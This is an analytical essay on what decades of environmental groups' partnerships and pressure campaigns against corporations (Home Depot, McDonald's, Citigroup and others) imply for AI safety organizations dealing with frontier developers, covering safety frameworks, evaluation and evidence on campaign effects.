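# Working with AI developers or campaigning against them: what environmental groups' experience implies for AI safety organizations

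## The two strategies, the groups that use them, and how to tell whether they work

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They still decide for themselves most of what they do to prevent serious harm. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that most risk-management initiatives were voluntary, although a few jurisdictions had begun to write some practices into law. Nonprofit organizations that want developers to be more careful therefore often deal with the companies directly. Some use cooperative engagement, which means trying to change a company by working with it, through advice, testing, joint projects or endorsement. Others use adversarial pressure, which means trying to change a company by harming its interests or threatening to, through protest,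 exposure, boycott, lawsuit or hostile lobbying.

Environmental groups have worked with corporations and campaigned against them for decades, and economists, lawyers and management scholars have studied the results. AI safety organizations have a much shorter history, and the environmental record is probably their closest precedent for how each approach affects a company and for what happens when some groups cooperate with it while others campaign against it.

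### Partners and critics

*Board Rooms and Jail Cells* (Galperin 2018) compares how two environmental groups have dealt with the same companies. The Nature Conservancy, a large American conservation group, describes its methods as non-confrontational. Its Business Council has included the chemical company Dow and the agricultural company Monsanto, as well as BP, Shell and Cargill. Greenpeace has blockaded Dow's Texas headquarters, organized a march against Monsanto, and faced lawsuits alleging racketeering and defamation.

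AI safety has a similar pair. METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI systems, has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon on trial risk assessments. It accepts no money from AI companies but makes heavy use of free access to their models. METR acknowledged in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that the need for good working relationships affected the design of the exercise, including the option for any company to withdraw without public notice.

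PauseAI, a protest movement, gathered outside Google DeepMind's London office on June 30, 2025. In February 2026, by its own count, more than 300 people marched past the London offices of OpenAI, Google and Meta to demand that chief executives publicly support a pause in frontier development (PauseAI, 2026). Its aims reach much further than METR's, but its immediate requests can be modest, so a group's tactics are a poor guide to how much it is demanding. According to PauseAI's *The Google DeepMind Protest* (2025), the group asked Google to keep promises it had already made, by publishing timely test reports and naming the outside bodies that tested each model. METR also wants outsiders to see more of what developers are doing.

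In *The Industrial Organization of Private Politics*, the economist David Baron models two kinds of activist. A confrontational activist demands that a company change its practices and threatens a harmful campaign if it refuses. A cooperative activist offers expertise, or legitimacy that the company could not give itself. A concession is a change in conduct or policy that a company makes in response to a group's demand.

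Galperin's main point about the Nature Conservancy and Greenpeace is that both try to change companies without going through government. This is private politics, which Baron (2003), in *Private Politics*, introduced to economics as the study of conflicts that people resolve without relying on the law or the state. Public politics works through legislators, regulators or courts. The choice between private and public politics is separate from the choice between cooperation and pressure. Pressure can take the form of a lawsuit, which is public politics, or a boycott, which is private. Cooperation can also be public politics. In the U.S. Climate Action Partnership, environmental groups and large corporations jointly drafted recommendations that became the basis of a climate bill, which passed the House of Representatives in 2009 but never became law.

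### From lawsuits to direct dealing

American environmental groups began in public politics. Thomas Lyon, who studies business and the environment at the University of Michigan, tells the history in an essay for Resources for the Future, a Washington research institute. In the 1960s the Environmental Defense Fund (EDF) had an unofficial motto, "Sue the bastards!", and its first big victory ended the spraying of the pesticide DDT against mosquitoes on Long Island. The Clean Air Act and Clean Water Act of the 1970s required sharp cuts in pollution, which gave the groups many violators to sue. When the Reagan administration reduced enforcement in the 1980s, lawsuits by private groups became essential to enforcing the country's environmental statutes.

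Lawsuits of this kind depend on strong statutes, and passing new ones requires a willing legislature. Environmental groups generally lacked the money to compete with industry in lobbying and campaign contributions, so they had relied on going to court and on supplying information to policymakers and the public. After Republicans won the House in 1994, Lyon writes, new legislation became harder to pass, and the groups turned increasingly to the companies themselves. Some made demands and followed up with boycotts or negative publicity, as Rainforest Action Network did in its campaign over Home Depot's sales of old-growth wood. Others formed partnerships with companies that had expressed interest in doing better. Despite its litigious motto, EDF became one of the best-known partners, notably of McDonald's.

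The 1994 election probably sped up a shift that had already begun, since EDF's partnership with McDonald's dates from 1990. This timing fits Baron's (2003) observation, in a separate article for nonspecialists, that activists' reliance on private politics had grown over the previous decade. His example was Greenpeace's challenge to Coca-Cola over HFCs, refrigerant gases that warm the climate, which Coca-Cola promised to stop using in refrigeration by the 2004 Olympics. Trade is another possible explanation for the shift. The law professor Michael Vandenbergh, as summarized by Galperin, argues that a government that imports goods has little control over the pollution their production causes abroad, and that trade rules limit what it can do at the border. A large retailer can set conditions for its foreign suppliers by contract, so consumer pressure on the retailer reaches factories that domestic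 law does not.

Lyon is cautious about whether the shift was good for society. A regulation binds every company in an industry, while a campaign or partnership usually reaches a few. Private politics may draw effort away from effective regulation if such regulation is politically possible, but it may be the only way to change anything if industry can block regulation. AI safety groups don't know what legislatures will do either, so how much a group invests in campaigns and partnerships should depend partly on how likely it thinks effective regulation is.

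### What the groups want developers to do

A developer's safety practices are what it does to limit serious harm from its models, such as testing, security, release decisions, monitoring and disclosure. Many developers describe their intended practices in a safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The usual concerns are that a model could help someone build a biological weapon, carry out cyberattacks, or automate AI research.

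METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared twelve companies' safety frameworks as of December 2025. All twelve described measures against misuse of a released model, such as limits on access. Eleven covered the security of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and use to run it. Fewer companies made the commitments that could cost them the most. Nine named conditions for halting a release, and eight named conditions for halting development. Only seven aimed to design tests that bring out a model's full abilities. A dangerous model can appear safe if tests fail to do this.

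All twelve also expressed some intention to be accountable, through internal oversight, external oversight or both. Third-party evaluation, in which an outside body tests a model or reviews a developer's safety claims, is the form of accountability most relevant to groups like METR.

### Four outcomes, from promise to result

Groups of every kind like to announce victories, and the announcements often treat very different achievements as equal. It helps to place any claimed success on a ladder with four rungs:

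1. A promise made: the company says publicly that it will do something.
2. A policy adopted: the company writes rules, assigns responsibility for them and puts them into effect.
3. A policy kept: the company follows its rules, including when they are expensive or delay a product.
4. A risk reduced: serious harm becomes less likely than it would otherwise have been.

Google's record shows that a company can make a promise and publish a policy without giving outsiders enough information to check its conduct. In 2024 it promised to follow the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which it signed at a summit in Seoul, and it has also published a safety framework as its policy. Critics questioned whether it had kept its word in March 2025, when it released the model Gemini 2.5 Pro without the test report they expected. They also complained that the document Google later published gave no substantive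 detail about outside testing. A spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that the company was fulfilling its commitments and that outside testers, including the UK government's AI Security Institute, had examined the model. Without more detail about those tests, outsiders could not tell who was right.

The wording of a promise can also leave a company with little to do. Fifteen companies made eight safety commitments to the White House in 2023, and *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) notes that the first version covered models more powerful than the industry frontier at the time. A signatory with less advanced models might have kept parts of that version without changing anything. The International AI Safety Report's *Second key update* (2025) cautions that implementation of the frameworks can also be mixed.

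The last rung, lower risk, is the hardest to observe because nobody can count catastrophes that did not happen. A company may also keep a policy without reducing risk. Lyon points out that an environmental group's endorsement may raise a product's sales enough to increase total pollution, even though the company now makes each unit more cleanly. Similarly, a respected evaluator's involvement could lead customers to trust an AI model with riskier work than its safeguards can support.

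### Why a promise after a campaign proves little

Suppose a group campaigns against a company for a year and the company then makes the promise the group wanted. Judging what the campaign achieved requires knowing what the company would have done without it. The company might have acted anyway because a competitor had, because a regulation was coming, or because its own staff had argued for the change.

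The order of events can rule out some claims about what caused a company to act. According to PauseAI's account of its DeepMind protest, Google published a short document about Gemini 2.5 Pro "under pressure" about a month after the model's release. That was well before the protest on June 30, so the protest cannot have caused it. Pressure from other critics may have, but Google may equally have planned to publish it then.

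A deeper difficulty is how groups choose their targets. Lyon observes that campaigners find "weak" firms attractive, meaning firms that signal a desire to change, but these are also the most likely to change on their own. In an invented example, 50 of 100 companies are ready to change and 50 are reluctant. Over the next few years, 80% of the ready companies and 20% of the reluctant ones will adopt a new policy, whatever campaigners do. If campaigners target 40 ready companies and 10 reluctant ones, 34 of the 50 targets will adopt the policy (32 ready, 2 reluctant), compared with 16 of the 50 others (8 ready, 8 reluctant). The campaigns will appear to have more than doubled the adoption rate, from 32% to 68%, even though they had no effect.

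Partnerships have the same problem, perhaps in a worse form, because a company that invites an environmental group in usually already wants to improve. The bias can also make a group look less effective than it is. A group that campaigns against only the most stubborn companies will have a poor record even if its campaigns cause some of them to change.

Lists of successful campaigns don't show how often campaigns fail or whether the companies would have changed anyway. Vandenbergh noted that many of the firms he examined, including Home Depot and Staples, had adopted environmental requirements after campaigns or boycotts, but that he could not fully establish which firms activists had targeted. Better evidence counts failed campaigns and compares targeted companies with untargeted ones that seemed equally ready to change beforehand. Such evidence was slow to arrive. Resources for the Future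 still described the new strategies as "poorly understood" in its announcement of a 2010 launch event for Lyon's book on the subject, *Good Cop/Bad Cop*.

### When two approaches are complements

People who favor using both approaches often say that the two complement each other. In economics, two activities are complements when doing more of one raises the return from doing more of the other, which is a stronger claim than that both are useful. Ennen and Richter (2009), in *The Whole Is More Than the Sum of Its Parts*, trace the modern version of this definition to the economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts.

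Let C stand for cooperation and A for adversarial pressure, and let each equal 1 when some group is using it and 0 when none is. Write V(C, A) for the outcome, on whichever rung of the ladder is of interest. Then C and A are complements if

V(1,1) − V(0,1) > V(1,0) − V(0,0).

The left side is the gain from adding cooperation when pressure is present, and the right side is the gain when pressure is absent. Adding V(0,1) − V(0,0) to both sides gives an equivalent test, that the gain from using both strategies exceeds the sum of the gains from using each alone. So if pressure makes cooperation more productive, cooperation makes pressure more productive by the same amount. If the inequality is reversed, the two strategies are substitutes.

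The numbers in this table are invented. They give the percentage chance that a developer adopts a certain safety policy and keeps it.

| | No pressure | Pressure |
|---|---|---|
| No cooperation | 10 | 40 |
| Cooperation | 30 | 50 |

Both approaches help here, and using both gives the best result. But cooperation adds 20 points without outside pressure and only 10 with it, so the two are substitutes. This could happen if the companies that listen to advisers are mostly the same ones that give way to protesters, so that one group spends much of its effort on companies the other has already influenced. Funding both might still be worthwhile if the last 10 points justify the cost.

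The approaches would be complements only if the bottom right figure exceeded 60. Protest might raise it that far by making a company keener to reach an agreement with a moderate group. Scholars of social movements use the term "radical flank effect" for the influence, helpful or harmful, that radical groups have on what moderate groups achieve. A figure below 40 would mean adding cooperation did damage. One possible cause is a shield, the protection from other critics that a company gains by partnering with a respected group.

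Whether pressure and expert advice are substitutes or complements can also depend on the rung. They might be substitutes in winning promises, if either is enough to produce one, and complements in getting policies kept, if a company needs both a reason to act and someone who knows how. Measuring success in percentages adds another complication, because a chance can't exceed 100%. If each approach alone raised the chance from 10% to 60%, the two together would have to raise it above 110% to count as complements, so two very effective approaches can never pass the test on this scale.

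Research on companies' internal practices gives no reason to assume that any two approaches will complement each other. Ennen and Richter reviewed 73 empirical studies, nearly all about firms' own resources and practices. Results were mixed in the 44 studies that examined interactions among a few separate elements, but nearly all of the 29 that compared whole systems of practices found that firms with complementary systems did better. When a study finds no interaction between two practices, the reason may therefore be that researchers left out a third element that matters.

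The problem of how groups choose companies also affects tests for complementarity. Susan Athey and Scott Stern showed in *An Empirical Framework for Testing Theories About Complimentarity in Organizational Design* that several common methods give biased answers when researchers cannot see differences in how much firms gain from each practice. A famous consumer brand, for instance, is both a desirable partner and a vulnerable target, and its managers may respond strongly to either approach. If many of the companies that face both approaches are such brands, they will change more than the others, and a researcher could credit the combination with an effect that came from the brands' unusual concern for their reputations.

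## How a campaign makes a company change

A company gives in to a campaign when its managers come to believe that refusing would cost more than conceding, at least if they care only about profit. Campaigners can therefore raise the expected cost of refusing by making more trouble, or lower the cost of conceding by asking for less. Managers have to guess at both costs, and their estimate for conceding should include any further demands that a concession would invite.

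Rainforest Action Network (RAN), a campaigning group based in San Francisco, put this kind of pressure on Home Depot, the world's largest home improvement retailer, in the late 1990s. In an essay for Resources for the Future, Lyon treats the campaign as a classic example of how threats from environmental groups work. Enough has been written about it to trace it from the choice of target to the arguments, more than twenty years later, over whether the company had done enough.

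### Choosing the target

RAN targeted Home Depot after learning that it could win a fight over one forest without reducing logging overall. Krill (2001), a RAN organizer, gives the history in *Felling the Lumbering Giants*. In 1995 RAN campaigned to save Headwaters Forest, a stand of old redwoods in California. The campaign succeeded, and western red cedar from British Columbia became the leading alternative to redwood. RAN was also trying to protect Clayoquot Sound, in British Columbia. The logging company there agreed to leave the area alone and moved north into the Great Bear Rainforest.

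By 1997 campaigners had concluded that they needed to reduce demand. Wood from the Great Bear Rainforest and the Amazon was sold in the same chain stores, and Home Depot alone had about 10% of the American lumber market. A single concession from Home Depot could therefore affect many forests. Its stores also gave supporters across the country somewhere to protest, which a remote logging site did not.

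Home Depot looked fairly willing to change before the campaign. According to its *Sustainable Forestry Report*, its stores were offering certified wood as early as 1994. In May 1997, according to the Global Nonviolent Action Database's *Rainforest Action Network gets Home Depot to stop buying old growth wood*, the company told environmental groups that it had stopped buying and selling wood from old-growth redwood forests. RAN thought the company was moving too slowly, and the groups came to believe that it had broken its word. In October 1998, they launched a nationwide campaign demanding that it stop selling all old-growth wood.

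### From the first protests to the pledge

On the first day of action, protesters appeared at 75 of Home Depot's 713 stores. Some took over the intercom to announce which aisle held old-growth products, and three in New York locked themselves to the merchandise. In *RAN30*, the group's own retrospective, Herrera counts more than 600 demonstrations and more than 250,000 letters, calls, faxes and emails over the whole campaign. Few of these actions can have cost the company much individually, and a threat to its growth was probably more serious. Krill mentions that Home Depot was refused zoning permits for new stores, and E Magazine's *Making Change, One Share at a Time* reported that RAN's efforts had slowed store openings.

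Investors also pressured Home Depot. At its annual meeting in May 1999, shareholders voted on a resolution calling on the company to phase out old-growth wood. Trillium Asset Management, an investment firm that filed the resolution jointly with the As You Sow Foundation, reports 11% support. The Global Nonviolent Action Database describes a nine-to-one vote in favor of ending the sales, but Trillium's figure is more believable and is close to a nine-to-one vote against. Although the resolution failed, chief executive Arthur Blank told the meeting that resolving the old-growth issue was one of the company's top three priorities. Home Depot still objected to "arbitrary deadlines" because it feared losing business to competitors that continued to sell the wood.

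That month an activist in a bear costume, carrying a bullhorn, attached himself to the rafters above the cash registers of a Toronto store next to Home Depot Canada's headquarters. Annette Verschuren, who ran the Canadian business, was in the store that day. By Krill's account, she later told RAN that she had ignored the protests until "you guys put that monkey in my store," and promised a commitment within months. But she had already announced in March that the company was joining a council that promoted certified wood, though the stunt may have made the issue more urgent for her.

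On August 26, 1999, Blank pledged that by the end of 2002 the company would stop selling wood from "endangered areas," including certain products made of redwood, cedar and lauan (a tropical hardwood), and would give preference to certified wood. The Global Nonviolent Action Database attributes the decision partly to fear of a consumer backlash. It also cites a survey in which 75% of Americans said they would prefer environmentally friendly products if prices were equal, which suggests the company saw some commercial advantage in acting first.

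Home Depot's competitors soon followed. Activists immediately contacted its ten largest rivals, and within two months the biggest, Lowe's, had sent RAN a letter committing to a stronger and faster policy, before anyone had organized a demonstration against it. In 2000 two of the largest American home builders, Centex and Kaufman & Broad, agreed to the campaign's demands a week before protests against them were due to begin. The Home Depot campaign had evidently made RAN's threats believable, which raised H for every other company in the business. Each new commitment also lowered K, because fewer competitors were still free to sell the wood that the others had given up.

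### What became of the pledge

Home Depot had made a promise and adopted a policy, the first two rungs of the ladder, but it kept the policy only in part. The Global Nonviolent Action Database reports that by 2003 more than 70% of its products were free of old-growth wood and that it had finished tracing its wood from store to stump. *Do better on sustainable wood, greens tell Home Depot*, in the timber trade publication TTJ, reported that the company had cut its purchases of Indonesian lauan by 70% but did not intend to stop importing it. RAN called the progress "impressive" but complained that Home Depot had failed to lead the market away from old-growth wood.

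Some of this disagreement arose because the pledge did not specify who would decide which areas were endangered or whose certificates would count. Krill was already worried about definitions in 2001, when two other retailers, Wickes and Lanoga, were claiming that the Great Bear Rainforest was not endangered.

Some evidence comes from the forests themselves. Krill writes that several of the largest logging companies in the Great Bear Rainforest agreed to a moratorium in the areas most critical for conservation. In 2003, according to the Global Nonviolent Action Database, Home Depot used its buying power to keep two large Chilean logging companies from buying land where forest was being cleared. These are real gains if the logging did not move elsewhere, as it had after Headwaters and Clayoquot Sound, but no one seems to have measured whether it moved.

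Monitoring the pledge took years. Trillium met senior managers annually to review it. In 2022 another investor, Green Century, proposed a resolution asking the company to report on how it could do more to eliminate deforestation and the degradation of primary forests in its supply chains. The resolution won 64.66% of the vote, according to *Report on deforestation at The Home Depot, Inc*, published by the investor network PRI. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, complained in *On Forests, Home Depot Fails to Meet the Moment* that the company's eventual response left out forest degradation, although nearly 80% of its wood came from North America, where degradation is a major threat. The company later tightened its rules again, requiring wood from additional high-risk regions to be certified or plantation-grown by the end of its 2026 fiscal year, according to Sustainability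 Magazine's *How The Home Depot Became a Leader in Sustainable Forestry*.

### Citigroup, Kimberly-Clark and Mitsubishi

RAN next applied the same approach to finance, targeting Citigroup because it was lending to infrastructure projects that threatened ecosystems and indigenous peoples. According to *Extending Nonmarket Strategy* (Baron, Neale and Rao, 2016), Citigroup eventually joined three other banks in establishing the Equator Principles, a set of standards for the projects they finance. A decade later, 80 banks in 34 countries had adopted the principles.

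A shared standard addresses the objection Home Depot raised about its competitors. If one bank turns down a damaging project, a rival can lend the money and collect the fees, and the project goes ahead anyway. When most of the large lenders follow the same rules, each loses less business by refusing. The number of banks that sign up measures only how many adopted the policy. Finding out whether the campaign protected any forests would require knowing which loans the banks refused or changed because of the rules, and whether other lenders then financed those projects instead.

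Greenpeace's campaign against Kimberly-Clark also targeted a buyer rather than the loggers. Lyon credits the campaign with convincing the company to stop making tissue paper from virgin boreal forests in Canada.

Some companies negotiate before they know how much damage a campaign can do. When Rainforest Action Network (RAN) organized a boycott of three Mitsubishi companies, most of the companies' lawyers and public relations experts advised against talks. The executives negotiated anyway, according to *Turning Conflict Into Cooperation* in Stanford Social Innovation Review, and the resulting agreement helped bring sustainable forestry practices to some 400 companies.

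### How much a campaign costs its target

Share prices offer one way of estimating H. The usual method is to work out how a company's shares normally move with the market, and then to see whether they do worse than that around the time of a protest. On day t the "abnormal" return is

AR(t) = R(t) − [a + b × M(t)],

where R(t) is the return on the company's shares and M(t) is the return on the whole market. The constants a and b come from the share's behavior over the months before the protest. Adding up the abnormal returns over several days gives the total effect.

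*Through the mud or in the boardroom* (Eesley, DeCelles and Lenox, 2016) cites earlier evidence that social movements can affect share prices. It covers 342 protests against listed American companies, all reported by the New York Times between 1962 and 1990. From 20 days before a protest to five days after it, the target's shares did 1.03% worse on average than the market's movements would predict. Without the 68 protests that coincided with other important company news, such as layoffs or earnings announcements, the figure falls to 0.40%.

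Protests over labor issues lowered share prices by roughly four percentage points more than other protests did, and protests over consumer issues by roughly five and a half points more. Environmental protests had no clear effect of their own. Each additional paragraph of coverage in the Times was associated with a further loss of about 0.1 percentage points, but the size of the crowd and the presence of a boycott made no measurable difference. Shares fell less if the company had received heavy coverage in the previous year, perhaps because investors already knew its faults.

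Investors may take environmental campaigns more seriously now. In a newer dataset of campaign events, share prices fell by about 0.26% when the campaign was about an environmental issue and did not change significantly when it was about another issue. For a company worth $100 billion, that is a $260 million loss, which is worth avoiding with a cheap concession but not by giving up a product line worth billions.

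Managers also worry about harms other than a fall in the share price. Campaigns take up their time and run up legal and public relations bills. *The Role of NGOs in Corporate Governance* (2025) found that campaigns had adverse personal consequences for executives and made shareholders dissatisfied. A chief executive may therefore concede to keep their job, even when the company could easily absorb the damage. Fear of legislation can also add to H. In a model by the economists Egorov and Harstad, a company that might be regulated regulates itself to head off public rules, and activists start and prolong boycotts to make such rules more likely.

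The type of harm a campaign does to a company depends on who is campaigning. Eesley and colleagues found that traditional activist groups relied on protests and boycotts, which attracted media attention. Religious groups and activist investors relied more on lawsuits and shareholder votes, which got less coverage but were associated with investors seeing the company as risky. A company with little public profile might be able to ignore protests and boycotts but still be vulnerable to lawsuits and shareholder votes.

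### Which demands succeed

The same demand can succeed with one company and fail with another. In *Firm responses to secondary stakeholder action*, Eesley and Lenox (2006) compiled more than 600 actions that outside groups took over environmental issues in the United States between 1971 and 2003. They argued that power, legitimacy and urgency depend on the combination of group, request and firm, so a group with power over a retailer may have none over a mining company.

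The Boston College Center for Corporate Citizenship's *What drives firm response to stakeholders* (2014), a brief for managers, reports that companies have responded more often to wealthier groups and to requests on issues the public seems to regard as legitimate. Companies were also more likely to respond well when a group targeted several of them at once, which fits the Home Depot and Citigroup cases. It is unclear why wealthier groups got more responses. Their money may pay for longer and more damaging campaigns, but it can also pay for research that helps them avoid companies that would refuse.

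Companies do less when their critics want different things. *Heterogeneous Stakeholder Pressure* (2026) used shareholder proposals to measure how scattered the demands on American companies were, in 785 observations, each covering one firm in one year. A wider spread of issues reduced later adoption of substantive social and environmental measures by 7.5 percentage points, and a wider spread of groups reduced it by 7.7 points. RAN's coalition, which included Greenpeace, the Sierra Club and Earth First!, avoided this problem by asking Home Depot for one thing.

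### Pressure from shareholders

An investor can put a demand to a company's other shareholders by filing a resolution. Most shareholder resolutions in the United States do not bind the board even if they pass, but directors who ignore one can lose shareholders' votes. NRDC's *Home Depot's Shareholders Should Oppose Board Leadership* pointed out that the large fund managers BlackRock and State Street say they may vote against directors who fail to respond to a proposal with majority or substantial support.

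Shareholder majorities are rare on forest issues. According to NRDC's *Home Depot Investors Call for Major Forest Policy Renovation*, the 2022 vote at Home Depot was only the second time that a forest-related resolution had passed over a company's opposition. Counting successful votes misses some of the concessions, however, because companies can also make them without a vote. Lowe's faced a similar proposal that year, and the investor withdrew it in exchange for a report on the company's plans. Lowe's published the report by the end of 2022, acting faster than Home Depot did.

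*NGO Activism* (2026) found that campaign groups tend to time their first campaign against a company to coincide with its annual shareholder meeting. These campaigns increased media coverage and made it more likely that someone would file a related shareholder proposal. They also brought in donations, so a group may benefit even if the company doesn't change.

*The Real Effects of Environmental Activist Investing* (2026) provides the best evidence that shareholder pressure can reduce companies' pollution. It tracked emissions of individual chemicals from individual plants. Companies that environmental investors had targeted cut their production-related emissions, and the air near their plants became cleaner. They did this by spending more on pollution control and by producing less waste in the first place. The paper rules out falling production and plant closures as explanations. The cuts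 hurt the companies' financial performance, so they did not pay for themselves.

Public accusations can produce less convincing improvements. *The Value of NGO Activism* (2025) examined what happened after groups accused companies of making misleading environmental or social claims. Firms criticized over the climate later reduced their emissions relative to the size of the business, both from their own operations and from the energy they bought. An earlier version of the paper concluded that firms cut their direct emissions by moving them into the supply chain. If so, total emissions fell little or not at all, even though the companies' own figures improved.

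Investors seem to have been part of why companies responded at all. *How NGO Activism Can Move the Dial on Sustainability*, the researchers' summary in INSEAD Knowledge, reports that emissions fell by 5.8% to 7.6% at companies where a large share was owned by investors subject to stewardship codes, which are rules or guidelines on how investors should oversee the companies they own.

### How companies avoid changing

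The easiest way for a company to respond to a campaign is to change what it says about itself. Hiatt, Grandy and Lee (2015), in *Organizational Responses to Public and Private Politics*, studied climate activism and American oil and gas firms between 1982 and 2010. Protests mostly led firms to change how they presented themselves to outsiders. When activists testified before Congress, firms were more likely to change their practices. A likely reason is that a protest threatens a firm's image, which better publicity may repair, while a hearing can lead to a law. The study covers one industry whose main product is the problem, so it probably understates what protest can get from a retailer that has other things to sell.

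Companies can also meet a demand for standards by writing their own. Environmentalists regarded the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) as the only credible certifier of wood. Logging companies had to undergo an evaluation and meet all of its requirements. When activists pressed the American timber industry to accept FSC certification, the industry's trade association and several nonprofits set up the Sustainable Forestry Initiative instead. Krill complained in 2001 that the association's members wrote the standards themselves and automatically counted as complying with them. Krill was not neutral, and the description applies only to the scheme's early years, but a scheme with such rules could not have excluded any member for bad logging.

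A weak rival standard is especially useful to a company that has promised to buy "certified" products without naming the certifier. Centex and 84 Lumber, which had both made commitments to the campaign, publicly listed the industry's scheme as just as valid as the FSC. Many other retailers with similar commitments did not seek the industry's certification. There was also too little FSC-certified wood to meet demand, because few large North American suppliers had yet obtained certification. Campaigners feared that retailers would use the shortage as an excuse, but some retailers may really have been unable to keep their promises on time.

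Finally, a company can refuse on principle. Lyon argues that a firm must either give in and face a string of further demands or build a reputation for refusing, because a middle course is hard to sustain. Suppose that a concession costs $10 million and sitting out the campaign costs $15 million. If this were the only campaign, the company should concede. But if conceding would invite two more demands that each cost $10 million to meet, the total would be $30 million, and refusing would be the better choice, provided that it discourages other campaigners.

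On the whole, frequent targets do not seem to harden in this way. A summary of research from the Alliance for Research on Corporate Sustainability reports that repeatedly targeted companies were more likely to set up board committees on social issues and to publish detailed reports on their conduct. Firms that took these steps then became more receptive to shareholders' social proposals than similar firms that did not, though managers may have intended the committees as a defense. *Friend or Foe* also found a 7% rise in targeted firms' climate patents, a sign of practical effort.

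### Do campaigners choose companies that are already willing?

Home Depot fits Lyon's claim that groups prefer "weak" targets well. It had been selling certified wood for years and had made a promise about redwood before the national campaign began. But it was also the largest company in its market, which would have given campaigners good reason to choose it even if it had shown no interest in forests.

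The larger datasets support part of the claim. strategy+business' *Sorting through Corporate Protest Tactics* summarizes Eesley and colleagues' study of campaigns against 331 large American firms since 1971. Firms that had given in before were more likely to face protests and boycotts, as Lyon would predict. But they were less likely to face contentious shareholder votes, presumably because investors thought a responsive company needed less pushing.

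Chiu and Kolstad (2025), in *NGO campaign responses to corporate environmental policies and practices*, found that companies faced more campaigns as their environmental policies improved, and also as their carbon dioxide emissions rose. The policy result could mean that groups look for willing companies. It could equally mean that they look for hypocrites, since a published policy lets critics demand that the company keep its promises, as PauseAI did with Google. The emissions result is evidence against Lyon's claim, because it means that groups also target companies simply for doing a lot of harm.

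These habits bias measured success rates in different directions. Choosing willing companies raises them, while choosing heavy polluters may lower them if those companies have the most to lose by changing. Targeting the same company repeatedly also distorts the rates. If a willing company grants three of four demands and a stubborn one refuses the only demand it receives, campaigners have won three campaigns out of five, or 60%. The average success rate across the two companies is only 37.5%, which better estimates a group's chance of success if it picked one of them at random.

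*Private Environmental Activism and the Selection and Response of Firm Targets* (Lenox and Eesley, 2009) was one of the first attempts to deal with this problem. It studied the choice of target and the company's response together, using American environmental campaigns from 1988 to 2003. Comparing targeted firms with similar untargeted ones also helps, but it can hide a campaign's effect if the untargeted firms change to avoid becoming the next target. Home Depot and Lowe's, for example, adopted policies on old-growth wood within about two months of each other. A researcher who used Lowe's as the comparison for Home Depot might have concluded that 600 demonstrations had no effect.

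## How a partnership changes a company, and what it costs the partner

A partnership mostly makes it easier for a company to change, rather than penalizing it for refusing, as a campaign does. An environmental group that knows how to cut waste or pollution can save a company from having to work it out alone, and the group's approval of the result can bring the company good publicity. The partnership is risky for the group because its supporters may see it as a betrayal and because the group cannot control what the company does next.

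### What each side brings

The group brings the company expertise and legitimacy, and may also protect it from opposition by other groups. *Ripple effects* (Odziemkowska and McDonnell, 2024) found that collaboration with one environmental group reduced protests and lawsuits from others as well.

*Friend or Foe* describes companies giving partners access to their buildings, documents and processes, even though the partners belong to movements that are often very critical of big companies. The company takes a risk in doing so, because a partner that leaves unhappy knows far more than a critic who never had that access. A company may also commit to a target, but some partnerships begin without one.

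A company can gain from its association with a respected group on the day it announces the partnership, but the group has to wait for the company to change. The terms of the agreement therefore matter a great deal to the group.

### McDonald's and the Environmental Defense Fund

McDonald's originally adopted foam packaging partly for environmental reasons. According to *McDonald's Corporation*, a Stanford business school case by Lattin and Lubetkin (1991), the company began replacing paper with polystyrene in 1976 after impact reports found that the plastic used less energy, took up less landfill and could be recycled. By 1990 the public had turned against foam, and customers were putting pressure on McDonald's. EDF had contacted the company in 1989 to discuss its solid waste, as the Christian Science Monitor's *Mac Attack on Solid Waste* reported, and the two eventually set up a task force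 of EDF researchers and senior McDonald's officials.

EDF and McDonald's were both wary when they agreed the terms. According to the Los Angeles Times' *McDonald's to Do Away With Foam Packages*, EDF would take no payment, and McDonald's could not use EDF's name for promotion. McDonald's did not promise to follow EDF's advice, and the two had not agreed to publish a joint report. EDF therefore had no income to lose if it criticized McDonald's, but it also had no way to make the company act.

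EDF's staff worked in McDonald's restaurants, where they asked, for instance, whether drinks needed lids. The first result came after about three months, when McDonald's announced that it would phase out foam, starting with products that used 75% of its foam containers. McDonald's had nearly kept foam and had told EDF that it was planning to expand foam recycling to all its restaurants. EDF argued against the plan by phone and in meetings. By the newspaper's account, the most persuasive point was that paper would suit the restaurants just as well and cut the bulk of the packaging by 90%. Recycling in the restaurants would not have captured the 60% of packages that customers took away.

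It is hard to say how much EDF's expertise contributed to this decision. EDF had favored paper for years, so it was not a neutral adviser. It also told McDonald's how environmentalists were likely to react. Ed Rensi, who ran the company's American operations, said publicly that some studies found foam environmentally sound but that customers "just don't feel good about it."

The partnership went further than either side had planned. Its task force had meant only to recommend options, but by April 1991 McDonald's had adopted a waste reduction policy and a detailed action plan, which put it on the second rung of the ladder. The two sides also wrote a joint report after all. A McDonald's witness explained in court that the company had found many ways to reduce waste that also made practical sense for its business (McSpotlight, *Day 008*, 1994).

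The best-known result is a 30% fall in waste from McDonald's restaurants. In a tenth-anniversary announcement, the Environmental Defense Fund attributed the fall to recycling more than 1 million tons of corrugated cardboard, in which most of the company's supplies arrive. Redesigned packaging, including the replacement for the foam clamshell, had eliminated another 150,000 tons.

A rough calculation supports the 30% figure. The Roanoke Times reported that McDonald's American restaurants sent 2 million pounds of garbage a day to landfills and incinerators before the changes. That is 1,000 tons a day, or about 3.65 million tons over ten years. The recycled cardboard equals about 27% of that total and the packaging savings about 4%. Both percentages would be smaller if the total included the chain's growth during the decade, and measuring by weight understates the benefit of eliminating foam,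 which is light and bulky. Still, most of the reduction seems to have come from recycling cardboard boxes that customers never saw.

The partnership with EDF probably caused some of the 30%, but without a comparison group nobody can say how much. McDonald's already had recycling programs in New England and Southern California, and it might have expanded them without EDF to save on garbage collection.

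### Walmart and its suppliers

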